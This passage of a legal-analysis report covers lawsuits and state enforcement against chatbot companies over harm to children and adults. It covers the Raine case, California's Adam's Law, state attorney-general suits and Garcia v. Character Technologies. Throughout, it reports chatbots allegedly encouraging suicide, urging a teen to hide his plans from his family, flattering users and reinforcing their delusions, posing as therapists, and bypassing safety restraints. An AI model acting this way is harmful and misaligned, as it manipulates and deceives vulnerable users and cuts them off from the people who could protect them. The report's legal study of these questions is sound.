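Seven other plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in November 2025 and asked for one judge to manage their cases together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines, who had sued first and had the most to lose from a delay, opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on February 3, recommended coordinating twelve suits in San Francisco, including four later ones, and paused them all until a trial judge was in place.

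Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group of coordinated suits, which has grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal. Each plaintiff must still prove their own injury and its cause, because coordination does not merge the claims. Coverage up to December 1, 2026 mentions no trial date, settlement or ruling on liability in the Raine case.

### The other suits

Most of the plaintiffs whose stories are public are adults, or are suing over an adult's death. Of the twelve suits in the February order, only two concerned minors, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This table groups some of the main suits in California's state courts, with the user's age where known.

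| Alleged harm | Users under 18 | Adult users |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Adam Raine (16), Amaurie Lacey (17), Mathias Habib (15) | Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26), Joseph Ceccanti (48), Alice Carrier |
| Delusions or other psychological injury | None identified | Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin |
| Harm to another person | None identified | The man who killed Suzanne Adams, Jane Doe's former boyfriend |
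| Dangerous medical advice | None identified | A Florida pastor |

Mathias Habib lived in Lebanon and died in April 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). The family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced the suit in October along with two others.

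Some plaintiffs survived, including a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

In other suits the injured person was not the one using ChatGPT. Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her executor, a bank, is suing in state court, while her son's estate is suing in federal court. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, finding that the state cases would not resolve every claim in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

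Jane Doe, another plaintiff, says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her while it reinforced his delusions about her. One of her claims in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. She quickly won a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order is meant to prevent harm while the case continues and does not decide who is liable.

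The medical suits concern advice that users followed. The pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy blame her death on a schedule ChatGPT designed for reducing her medication.

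Adults have no claim under Adam's Law, even if their injuries are similar to a child's. They can sue under SB 243, but only over events since it took effect on January 1, 2026, so it doesn't cover the earliest suits.

The Habib conversations took place after that date, but in Lebanon. California courts presume that the state's statutes do not apply to events outside the state. The family could argue that OpenAI designs and runs ChatGPT in California. The same dispute would arise under Adam's Law for a child abroad.

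### The same conduct after July 2027

If OpenAI treated another 16-year-old as the Raines say it treated Adam, much of that conduct would fall under section 21812(d). The table compares their main allegations with the law's text on GovBuddy.

| Allegation | Duty | Would it be a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that encouraged suicide and helped with the plan | Paragraph 1, crisis protocol; paragraph 5, forbidden outputs | Very probably, if OpenAI had loosened its own safeguards |
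| No action after 377 flagged messages | Paragraph 1, response to an imminent threat | Only if OpenAI had determined that a threat was credible and imminent |
| Urging him to hide his plans from his family | Paragraph 5, discouraging a child from sharing safety concerns | Yes, if OpenAI's preventive measures were unreasonable |
| Claiming to know him better than his brother did | Paragraph 5, claims of special understanding | Yes, if OpenAI's preventive measures were unreasonable |
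| Constant validation | Paragraph 5, excessive praise or flattery | Uncertain, because agreeing with someone is not always praise |
| More than 300 chats a day | Paragraph 3, time limits | Yes, if he spent over two hours a day and no parent had changed the limit |
| Memory of intimate details | Paragraph 3, default settings | Not automatically, because memory may be on for a 16-year-old if there are effective guardrails |

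A violation of the time limit would be the easiest to prove, since OpenAI's records should show how long the boy spent on ChatGPT. The reply about hiding his plans might be more useful to his family. It came when he was considering letting someone stop him, so it would help to prove that the violation caused his death.

The 100 referrals in OpenAI's answer would probably satisfy the duty to refer a child to a crisis service, but not the rest of paragraph 1.

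Even under the law, OpenAI might not have warned the boy's parents before he died, because paragraph 1 lets an operator connect a child to a crisis line instead. Section 21812.5 contains a separate duty to notify a parent, but it applies only if the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed "based on" their conversations. The phrase could mean that the conversations caused the self-harm or that they revealed it. On the second reading, OpenAI would have had to contact the parents if it had looked at the photographs of injuries. That reading protects children better, but only prosecutors can enforce the section.

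Two other allegations, the lack of age checks and the shortened safety testing, also match duties that only prosecutors can enforce. The boy's parents would have to raise those failures in a negligence claim.

### Why the law does not reach back

California courts presume that a new statute applies only to later events. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to apply a new limit on damages to people injured before voters approved it. The court required either express wording or a very clear sign that lawmakers wanted the statute to apply to earlier events.

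Adam's Law contains neither. It delays most duties until July 1, 2027, which would make no sense if companies had already owed them in 2025. The Raines therefore cannot add a claim under it.

The presumption will be harder to apply to a child whose conversations span the start date. Suppose a 14-year-old begins talking to a chatbot about self-harm in March 2027 and injures herself in August. She can sue over replies and missing safeguards from July onwards. The operator would argue that the earlier conversations, which the law did not cover, caused her injury. Her lawyer would need to show that the later conversations were a substantial factor, perhaps with evidence that her use doubled over the summer.

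### Negligence per se

Negligence per se allows a plaintiff to use the violation of a safety law as proof of carelessness. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if four things are true:

1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused a death or an injury to a person or property.
3. The harm was of the kind that the law was meant to prevent.
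4. The injured person belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

A child who self-harms after a violation of Adam's Law would normally meet the last two conditions, so the dispute would be about the violation and its effect.

The presumption is most useful for duties that the statutory claim does not cover. Suppose an operator never checks ages and so gives a 13-year-old none of the child protections. She cannot sue under Adam's Law for the missing age check, but in a negligence suit she could argue that the operator should be presumed careless because it violated the law. Parents could make the same argument in a wrongful-death claim.

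An operator would reply that legislators allowed private suits over only five groups of duties, and that negligence per se would let families enforce the rest. This objection is fairly weak, because section 669 applies to many statutes that give nobody a right to sue. A better reply is that section 669 does not itself create a claim, so the family must still persuade the court that the operator owed the child a duty of care.

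The operator can also rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful company trying to obey the law would have done. This could excuse an operator whose session limit failed despite thorough testing. The presumption adds little in cases about forbidden outputs, because proving a violation already comes close to proving negligence.

Plaintiffs are already trying this approach with other statutes. According to Reason, four of the coordinated suits, those over Lacey, Shamblin, Enneking and Ceccanti, rely on the California crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That crime is a difficult basis for a claim against a chatbot company because it requires intent and direct participation, as a California appeals court held in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), where parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Unlike a recording, a chatbot takes part in a conversation,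 but the families would still have to prove what OpenAI intended, which a future family relying on Adam's Law would not have to do.

### The law as evidence of what was feasible

The Raines can also try to use Adam's Law as evidence without claiming that OpenAI violated it. When a jury weighs a product's risks and benefits, it considers, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible. Legislators have now required time limits, crisis protocols and parental controls. Forlini reported that OpenAI supported the bill, which suggests the company considered those measures feasible.

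OpenAI would reply that a law from September 2026 proves little about what it could have built by April 2025. AI systems changed a great deal in those 17 months. A judge might also exclude the evidence because jurors could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had broken the new law.

The Raines have better evidence in OpenAI's products. If the company once made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and still blocked requests for copyrighted material, it could presumably have ended Adam's conversations. The parental controls it added later may also help the Raines. California bars plaintiffs from proving negligence with safety improvements made after an injury, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not cover strict product liability. OpenAI therefore has another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

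### Why compliance is not a complete defence

After July 2027, operators will want to defeat negligence claims by showing that they complied with Adam's Law. California courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum. Obeying it is evidence of care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Suppose a chatbot ends each session after an hour, as the law requires, but 20 minutes into a session a child describes a detailed plan to kill himself. The operator could still be negligent if it ignored what he wrote.

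The best precedent for operators is *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A mother who read only Spanish gave her baby an aspirin product with warnings only in English, and the baby became severely ill. The California Supreme Court held that the maker did not have to add Spanish warnings, because lawmakers and regulators had considered the issue and required only English. An operator could argue that legislators also considered the length of a session and chose one hour, so a jury should not require 30 minutes.

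Section 21817 makes that argument harder because it preserves the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A court might still follow *Ramirez* on a precise question such as session length, but it is much less likely to do so on a broad duty such as "reasonable measures", which leaves most of the design to the operator.

Section 21817 also means that Adam's Law is not a child's only remedy. Operators can fairly argue, however, that the section preserves older claims without strengthening them. It does not change the result if a court decides that an operator owed no duty of care or that a chatbot is not a product, and it does not remove defences based on free speech or federal law.

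### AB 316 and the cause of a suicide

Since January 1, 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not, for example, accept that ChatGPT's replies led to a death but deny responsibility by arguing that the model produced them by itself.

Under AB 316, a company can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame other people. These defences will be hard to distinguish from the one the law forbids. For example, an operator might argue that no reasonable test would have predicted a particular reply. AB 316 allows this argument because it concerns foreseeability, even though it also depends on the model's unpredictability.

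It is unclear whether AB 316 applies to the Raine case, because Adam died before the law took effect. Under *Tapia v. Superior Court* (1991), new rules about how to conduct a trial can apply to older events, but rules that change the legal consequences of past conduct generally cannot. This may matter little, because OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death.

California's older cases give OpenAI some support. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, plaintiffs need to prove only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards, but that differs from intending to distress Adam.

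OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. Hospitals do owe that duty to patients in their care. OpenAI would argue that it is even further removed from its users than a pastor is from the people he counsels. The Raines can answer that they allege ChatGPT made the danger worse, not just that it failed to help, and that the general duty of care covers people who create a risk.

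The Raines have the better argument on foreseeability. *Tate* fits cases in which suicide is an unexpected result of some other wrong, such as a car accident. The Raines allege that OpenAI carelessly removed safeguards against suicide, and its software had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for suicide risk. OpenAI's position is stronger in cases of violence against others. It is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

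Proving that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death will be harder. OpenAI will point to his earlier suicidal thoughts and argue that he could have found the same information elsewhere. The family will rely on how quickly his use grew and on the replies that discouraged him from seeking help. Psychiatric experts will probably disagree about what would have happened if the conversations had ended in January.

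A California jury can divide fault for a death among everyone who contributed to it, including the person who died. It judges a teenager's conduct by what is reasonable at that age. If the jury valued the parents' loss of companionship at $5 million and assigned OpenAI 60 percent of the fault, the company would owe $3 million for that loss.

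## State attorneys general against chatbot companies

The private suits seek compensation for particular people, but a state attorney general can sue on behalf of the public. At least ten attorneys general sued chatbot companies in 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. The states rely mainly on general consumer-protection laws that predate chatbots. California is not a plaintiff in any of these suits.

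### Kentucky against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, many of which other users have created. Kentucky's Attorney General, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in Franklin Circuit Court on January 8, 2026. The complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), alleges that chatbots drew children into sexual role-play, encouraged self-harm and drug use, and gave mental health advice while calling themselves therapists. Some of the chatbots played characters from *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*. The company promised that children's safety was a "top priority".

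Two of the five counts use Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, which prohibits unfair, false, misleading or deceptive business practices. One concerns the company's safety claims, and the other its use of children's conversations to train its AI model. Two more rely on privacy law. The last is unjust enrichment, which can make a company give up money it would be unfair to keep. Kentucky wants an injunction, the company's gains and up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. If the company broke the injunction, it could owe up to $25,000 per violation.

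Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Kentucky argues that children can get around the ban by giving a false birth date, and that the company could reverse the change at any time. The first argument would be easier for a California prosecutor to use, because a user's unsupported statement of age is not enough under the state's draft age-checking rules.

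Kentucky first filed its complaint with many passages blacked out. State law limits what the Attorney General may publish from an investigation, and the office had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company. Coleman filed the full version on October 7. The full complaint describes a chatbot that told a user unhappy with their appearance to starve, and another that encouraged someone considering self-injury (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

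It is unclear how those chats were produced. The filing says some of the users were children, but does not give every user's age. If investigators produced some of the chats themselves, those would show what the product could do, but not that it had hurt a child in Kentucky. Character.AI has said it prioritises its users' safety, but had no immediate comment on the new filing. News coverage shows no ruling or settlement in the case.

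### Florida against OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in the state circuit court for Highlands County. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint of more than 80 pages with ten counts. The complaint relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The state also alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* also reports a public nuisance claim. Florida needs some of these other claims because the act does not cover claims for personal injury or death.

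In its deception claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI's advertising misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. OpenAI advertised to parents on LinkedIn that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections". Florida says that the free version had no age verification, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o to about a week. It also alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users too readily, makes children dependent on it and collects data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The complaint cites Adam Raine's death and the Florida State University shooting, which the state is also investigating in a separate criminal probe.

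Florida seeks damages, OpenAI's gains and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It also seeks court orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from collecting young children's data without verified parental consent.

The claim about children's data led to a dispute over which court should hear the case. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute, requires parental consent, but Florida cited it only to show that OpenAI had broken Florida law. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on September 10 that the judge had returned it after finding that the federal court had no jurisdiction. The case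 now continues in state court, where OpenAI can still raise federal law as a defence.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that it would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). OpenAI responded that safe development starts with companies' own actions and that it would work with states on industry-wide rules. News outlets have not reported a ruling.

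The request about minors follows from the complaint, but it goes much further than Adam's Law, which lets children use companion chatbots under certain conditions. The request about developing models is harder to justify under a consumer statute, because a model still in development has not yet misled anyone in Florida. OpenAI can also argue that an order to correct its advertising would deal with the deception.

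### The eight suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts under its own consumer-protection law. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about these risks.

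Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. If the information concerned a child's health or safety, Adam's Law would require an operator in California to take reasonable measures against such replies (section 21812(d), paragraph 5).

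The states want orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models until OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The possible penalties vary widely by state. Iowa's consumer fraud law allows up to $40,000 per violation, and Arizona's allows up to $10,000 per wilful violation.

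OpenAI replied that it already protects teenagers with parental controls, break reminders and, since August, a version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. It said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are relevant to how common the problem is, but an average can hide a few very heavy users, and Adam Raine was allegedly one. The new safeguards may weaken the case for an injunction, but they don't rebut claims about what OpenAI told parents before August.

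The eight cases are less than two months old. Because the states sued separately, courts may rule differently on the same conduct, and OpenAI has to defend itself in eight places at once.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A larger coalition of 42 states is still investigating. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on the coalition's behalf on June 12, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena demands records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and ChatGPT's tendency to flatter. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

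### What California has done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has so far pressured chatbot companies but has not joined the suits against them. In August 2025 he and 43 other attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies demanding better protection for children. The next month he and Delaware's Attorney General wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including a young Californian's.

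Bonta also had influence over OpenAI that most other attorneys general lacked, because the company began as a charity and needed California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. Both states let the plan go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI made commitments on safety. In January 2026, Bonta opened an investigation into xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of real people without their consent, and ordered the company to stop.

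California's attorney general doesn't need Adam's Law to sue. The state's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law already allow claims much like those of the eight states. He may prefer to wait for the 42-state investigation, though it is unclear whether California is part of it. He may also want to build a first case on the more specific duties that begin in July 2027.

### What the states must prove

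To prove deception, a state usually has to show that a company said something, or left something out, that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It doesn't normally have to prove that anyone was harmed. The wording of the claim matters a great deal. Character.AI can argue that "top priority" is a vague statement of values that nobody could test. OpenAI would have a harder time arguing this about "always-on" protections, because a court can check whether they were on.

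An unfairness claim does not require a misleading statement. Many states follow a federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. OpenAI's figures on schoolwork would help it show such benefits. Unfairness is harder to prove in Kentucky, where the statute defines "unfair" as unconscionable.

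| | Deception | Unfairness | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A misleading claim or omission | A seriously harmful or unconscionable practice | Breach of a listed duty |
| Injury | Usually unnecessary | Usually substantial injury | Unnecessary, but penalties depend on the number of affected children |
| Fault | Some states require wilfulness for penalties | Some states require wilfulness for penalties | Negligence or intent for penalties |
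| People protected | All consumers | All consumers | Children |

If an operator turns push notifications on by default for children and has never said anything about them, a deception claim would probably fail because the operator made no misleading statement. An unfairness claim would probably fail because the injury is small. Under Adam's Law, a prosecutor would need to show only that the notifications were on by default, how many children had that setting, and that the operator was careless.

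Adam's Law also allows larger penalties than some of these statutes. A company that wilfully broke Kentucky's law once for each of 10,000 children could owe $20 million. Under Adam's Law, it could owe up to $150 million for one intentional violation affecting the same number of children.

Consumer-protection law is better suited to other cases. An operator that tests its filters carefully, and so complies with paragraph 5, would still be acting deceptively if it advertised that they never fail. A consumer-protection suit can also cover an adult whose delusions a chatbot encouraged. A California prosecutor with evidence for claims under both laws would therefore have good reason to bring both.

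Adam's Law may help other states with their deception cases. An attorney general in Iowa or Kentucky could compare a chatbot with the child safety policy and audit summaries that its operator must publish in California.

### How far the Meta settlement is a guide

The largest result so far in child-safety enforcement came from social media. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenage social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state, as Levy reports. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. These bind only Meta, which soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. Kentucky Attorney General Coleman said the settlement "empowers parents" (WUKY, *Kentucky AG says Meta settlement 'empowers parents'*, 2026).

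The sum is about 9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $201 billion. Under Adam's Law, a single intentional violation affecting 1.2 million children would carry a maximum penalty of $18 billion. California has about 2.5 million residents aged 13 to 17, so only an operator whose users included a very large share of them could face that penalty for one violation.

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties under ordinary consumer law for misleading and unconscionable practices. The jurors found thousands of violations and counted each one separately.

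Other users produce most of the harmful material on Instagram, and a federal law shields platforms from much of the liability for what users post. In their cases against Meta, the states therefore concentrated on the company's design choices, such as features that keep teenagers scrolling, and on what it said about safety. In chatbot cases, the company's own system writes the replies, so a state can more easily connect the company with the words a child read.

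The states' case against Meta over excessive use depended on features that kept very large numbers of teenagers online for long periods. A similar case against ChatGPT would be weak if OpenAI's average of less than 15 minutes a day is right. The worst chatbot injuries seem to come from long, intimate conversations with a much smaller number of people. States can prove what happened in those conversations from the records, but they will find it harder to show that the same thing happened to hundreds of thousands of children.

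The number of states also affects their bargaining power. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and the settlement came almost three years later. Eight states have less bargaining power, though that could change if the 42-state investigation of OpenAI leads to a suit. Meta's payment shows what a very large company may pay to end claims by most states, so it is a poor estimate of what one state could win from a chatbot company.

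States can get help with the cost of such cases by hiring private law firms, which often work for a share of the money recovered. Kentucky's private firm played a leading role in litigation over opioids and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), a case about lead paint, the California Supreme Court allowed public bodies to pay lawyers a share of the recovery if government lawyers kept control of the case. A California prosecutor with a small budget could try the same arrangement.

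### Enforcement under other states' chatbot laws

Some states have chatbot laws of their own, with quite different ways of enforcing them.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Attorney General | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025 | State consumer-protection officials | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
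| Washington's companion chatbot law, in force from January 2027 | Attorney General and some injured users | Up to $7,500 per violation in public suits; actual losses in private ones |

New York law requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The law protects adults as well as children. The penalty depends on how long a violation lasts, so a company that went 100 days without a protocol could owe up to $1.5 million, regardless of how many users it had.

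Under Adam's Law, a negligent violation would reach the same maximum with 300 affected children. New York's formula is therefore harsher on a small start-up, while California's is far harsher on a company with many young users. New York's penalty of $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, is a minor expense for OpenAI. But it encourages a company to fix a fault quickly and avoids arguments over who counts as an affected child.

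Utah's law is narrower, covering only products that offer something like therapy. It restricts advertising in the chat and the sale of users' health information. Companies that file and follow a safety policy have a defence to certain claims. A $2,500 fine will matter to a large company only if officials can count many violations.

Washington treats a breach of its chatbot law as a breach of its general consumer-protection act, so the Attorney General does not have to prove separately that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Individuals can also sue, but the act requires an injury to "business or property". A child who lost $200 to a manipulative chatbot could sue in Washington but could not meet the $1,000 threshold in California. A child who suffered serious emotional distress but lost no money could sue under Adam's Law but not under Washington's act.

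## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the defences from speech and federal law

A chatbot company that harms a child can escape liability if federal law protects it. Companies have three main arguments: that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech, that Section 230, a federal statute, shields online services, and that federal policy displaces state rules on AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida considered the first argument and let the case continue. The parties settled before a higher court reviewed the ruling.

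### What Megan Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the suit before either side had presented evidence, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her May 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), sets out those allegations.

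Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Another chatbot called itself a licensed therapist. Within a few months he was spending more time alone and had quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media.

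In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could come home to her right then. It encouraged him to, and he died shortly afterwards.

Garcia also sued Character Technologies' two founders and their former employer, Google. The founders had developed a chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. After they left to start Character Technologies, Google supplied the new company with computing power. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced that Google would license its technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehire both founders.

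### Which claims survived

Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than his mother. The claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment continued.

The company argued that it had no duty to prevent a suicide because it never had custody of Sewell in the way a hospital has custody of a patient. Conway accepted that Garcia had cited no authority for a duty based on the company's control of its app. But Florida law also requires anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to take precautions against it, and she held that releasing a chatbot with known dangers could create that duty. The Raines can make a similar argument in California.

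Garcia's negligence per se claim relied on a Florida law that makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for a child under 16. Conway let the claim continue, noting that neither side had properly explained whether the chats met the law's definition of that crime. Her decision therefore gives little guidance on how a court would treat a similar claim based on Adam's Law.

The judge also refused to dismiss the claims against Google. Garcia had alleged that Google helped build the underlying model and knew of the model's dangers from its own researchers' warnings. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that at this stage the judge could not consider evidence of anything Google had since done to correct the problems.

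### Why the app counted as a product

Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, so a publisher is not strictly liable for dangerous advice in a book. Conway allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas in its characters' conversations. The design claims covered the missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content.

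This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. The characters stuttered and typed sounds such as "uhm", which was a design choice but also part of what they wrote. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would allow a design claim over almost any harmful reply.

California's trial courts have not settled the question either. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), a state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not decide how to classify its recommendation algorithms. The same year, the federal judge managing the national social media litigation in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product liability claims continue. The question does not affect claims under Adam's Law, which covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available, whether the chatbot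 is a product or a service.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Character.AI's motion, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), compared Garcia's suit to failed suits that blamed music, films, television and video games for injuries. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who were barred from buying its beer.

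Conway found that the company still had not shown that the replies were speech. It had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining what made a language model's output expressive. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media moderation. Barrett suggested that an algorithm written to remove posts expressing a particular view carries out a human choice, but that this may not be true if a company leaves the decision to a language model.

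Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she did not decide that it wasn't. The company could have raised the defence again with better arguments and evidence.

FIRE, a civil liberties group that defends free speech, called the judge's analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the request, arguing that the question was too important to wait until the end of a trial. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the conservative think tank AEI, also concluded that the ruling was mistaken.

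The critics are probably right that the First Amendment covers much of what chatbots write. A teenager who asks a chatbot to explain a war receives information, whether or not a human chose the words. This argument is about users' rights, which free-speech lawyers also stressed in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, so it does not require treating the chatbot as a speaker.

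California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2026 that programmers do not write a language model's replies or know them in advance, so the replies may be too remote from any human's expression to be protected as speech. Its staff argued that the state may stop an AI that is "operating on its own". But the committee also quoted law professor Cass Sunstein's warning that restrictions on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. California would be unwise to rely on *Garcia* alone to defend Adam's Law.

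Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, the company can sometimes be liable for them. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability for the driver's death and rejected its First Amendment defence. A chatbot message urging one particular child to act is closer to that broadcast than to a song about suicide.

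### The settlement and what it leaves open

On January 7, 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Browning's law review article *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026) lists similar suits in New York, Texas and Colorado.

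A settlement creates no precedent, and Conway's order does not bind any other judge. It applied Florida law to unproven allegations. The order helps families in practice because it let Garcia's lawyers demand internal documents, which gives a company a reason to settle. It did not discuss Section 230.

No appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that companies were making similar arguments in other cases, and it knew of no authoritative decision on them. The coordinated ChatGPT suits in San Francisco may produce one for California.

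### Challenging the whole law or one rule

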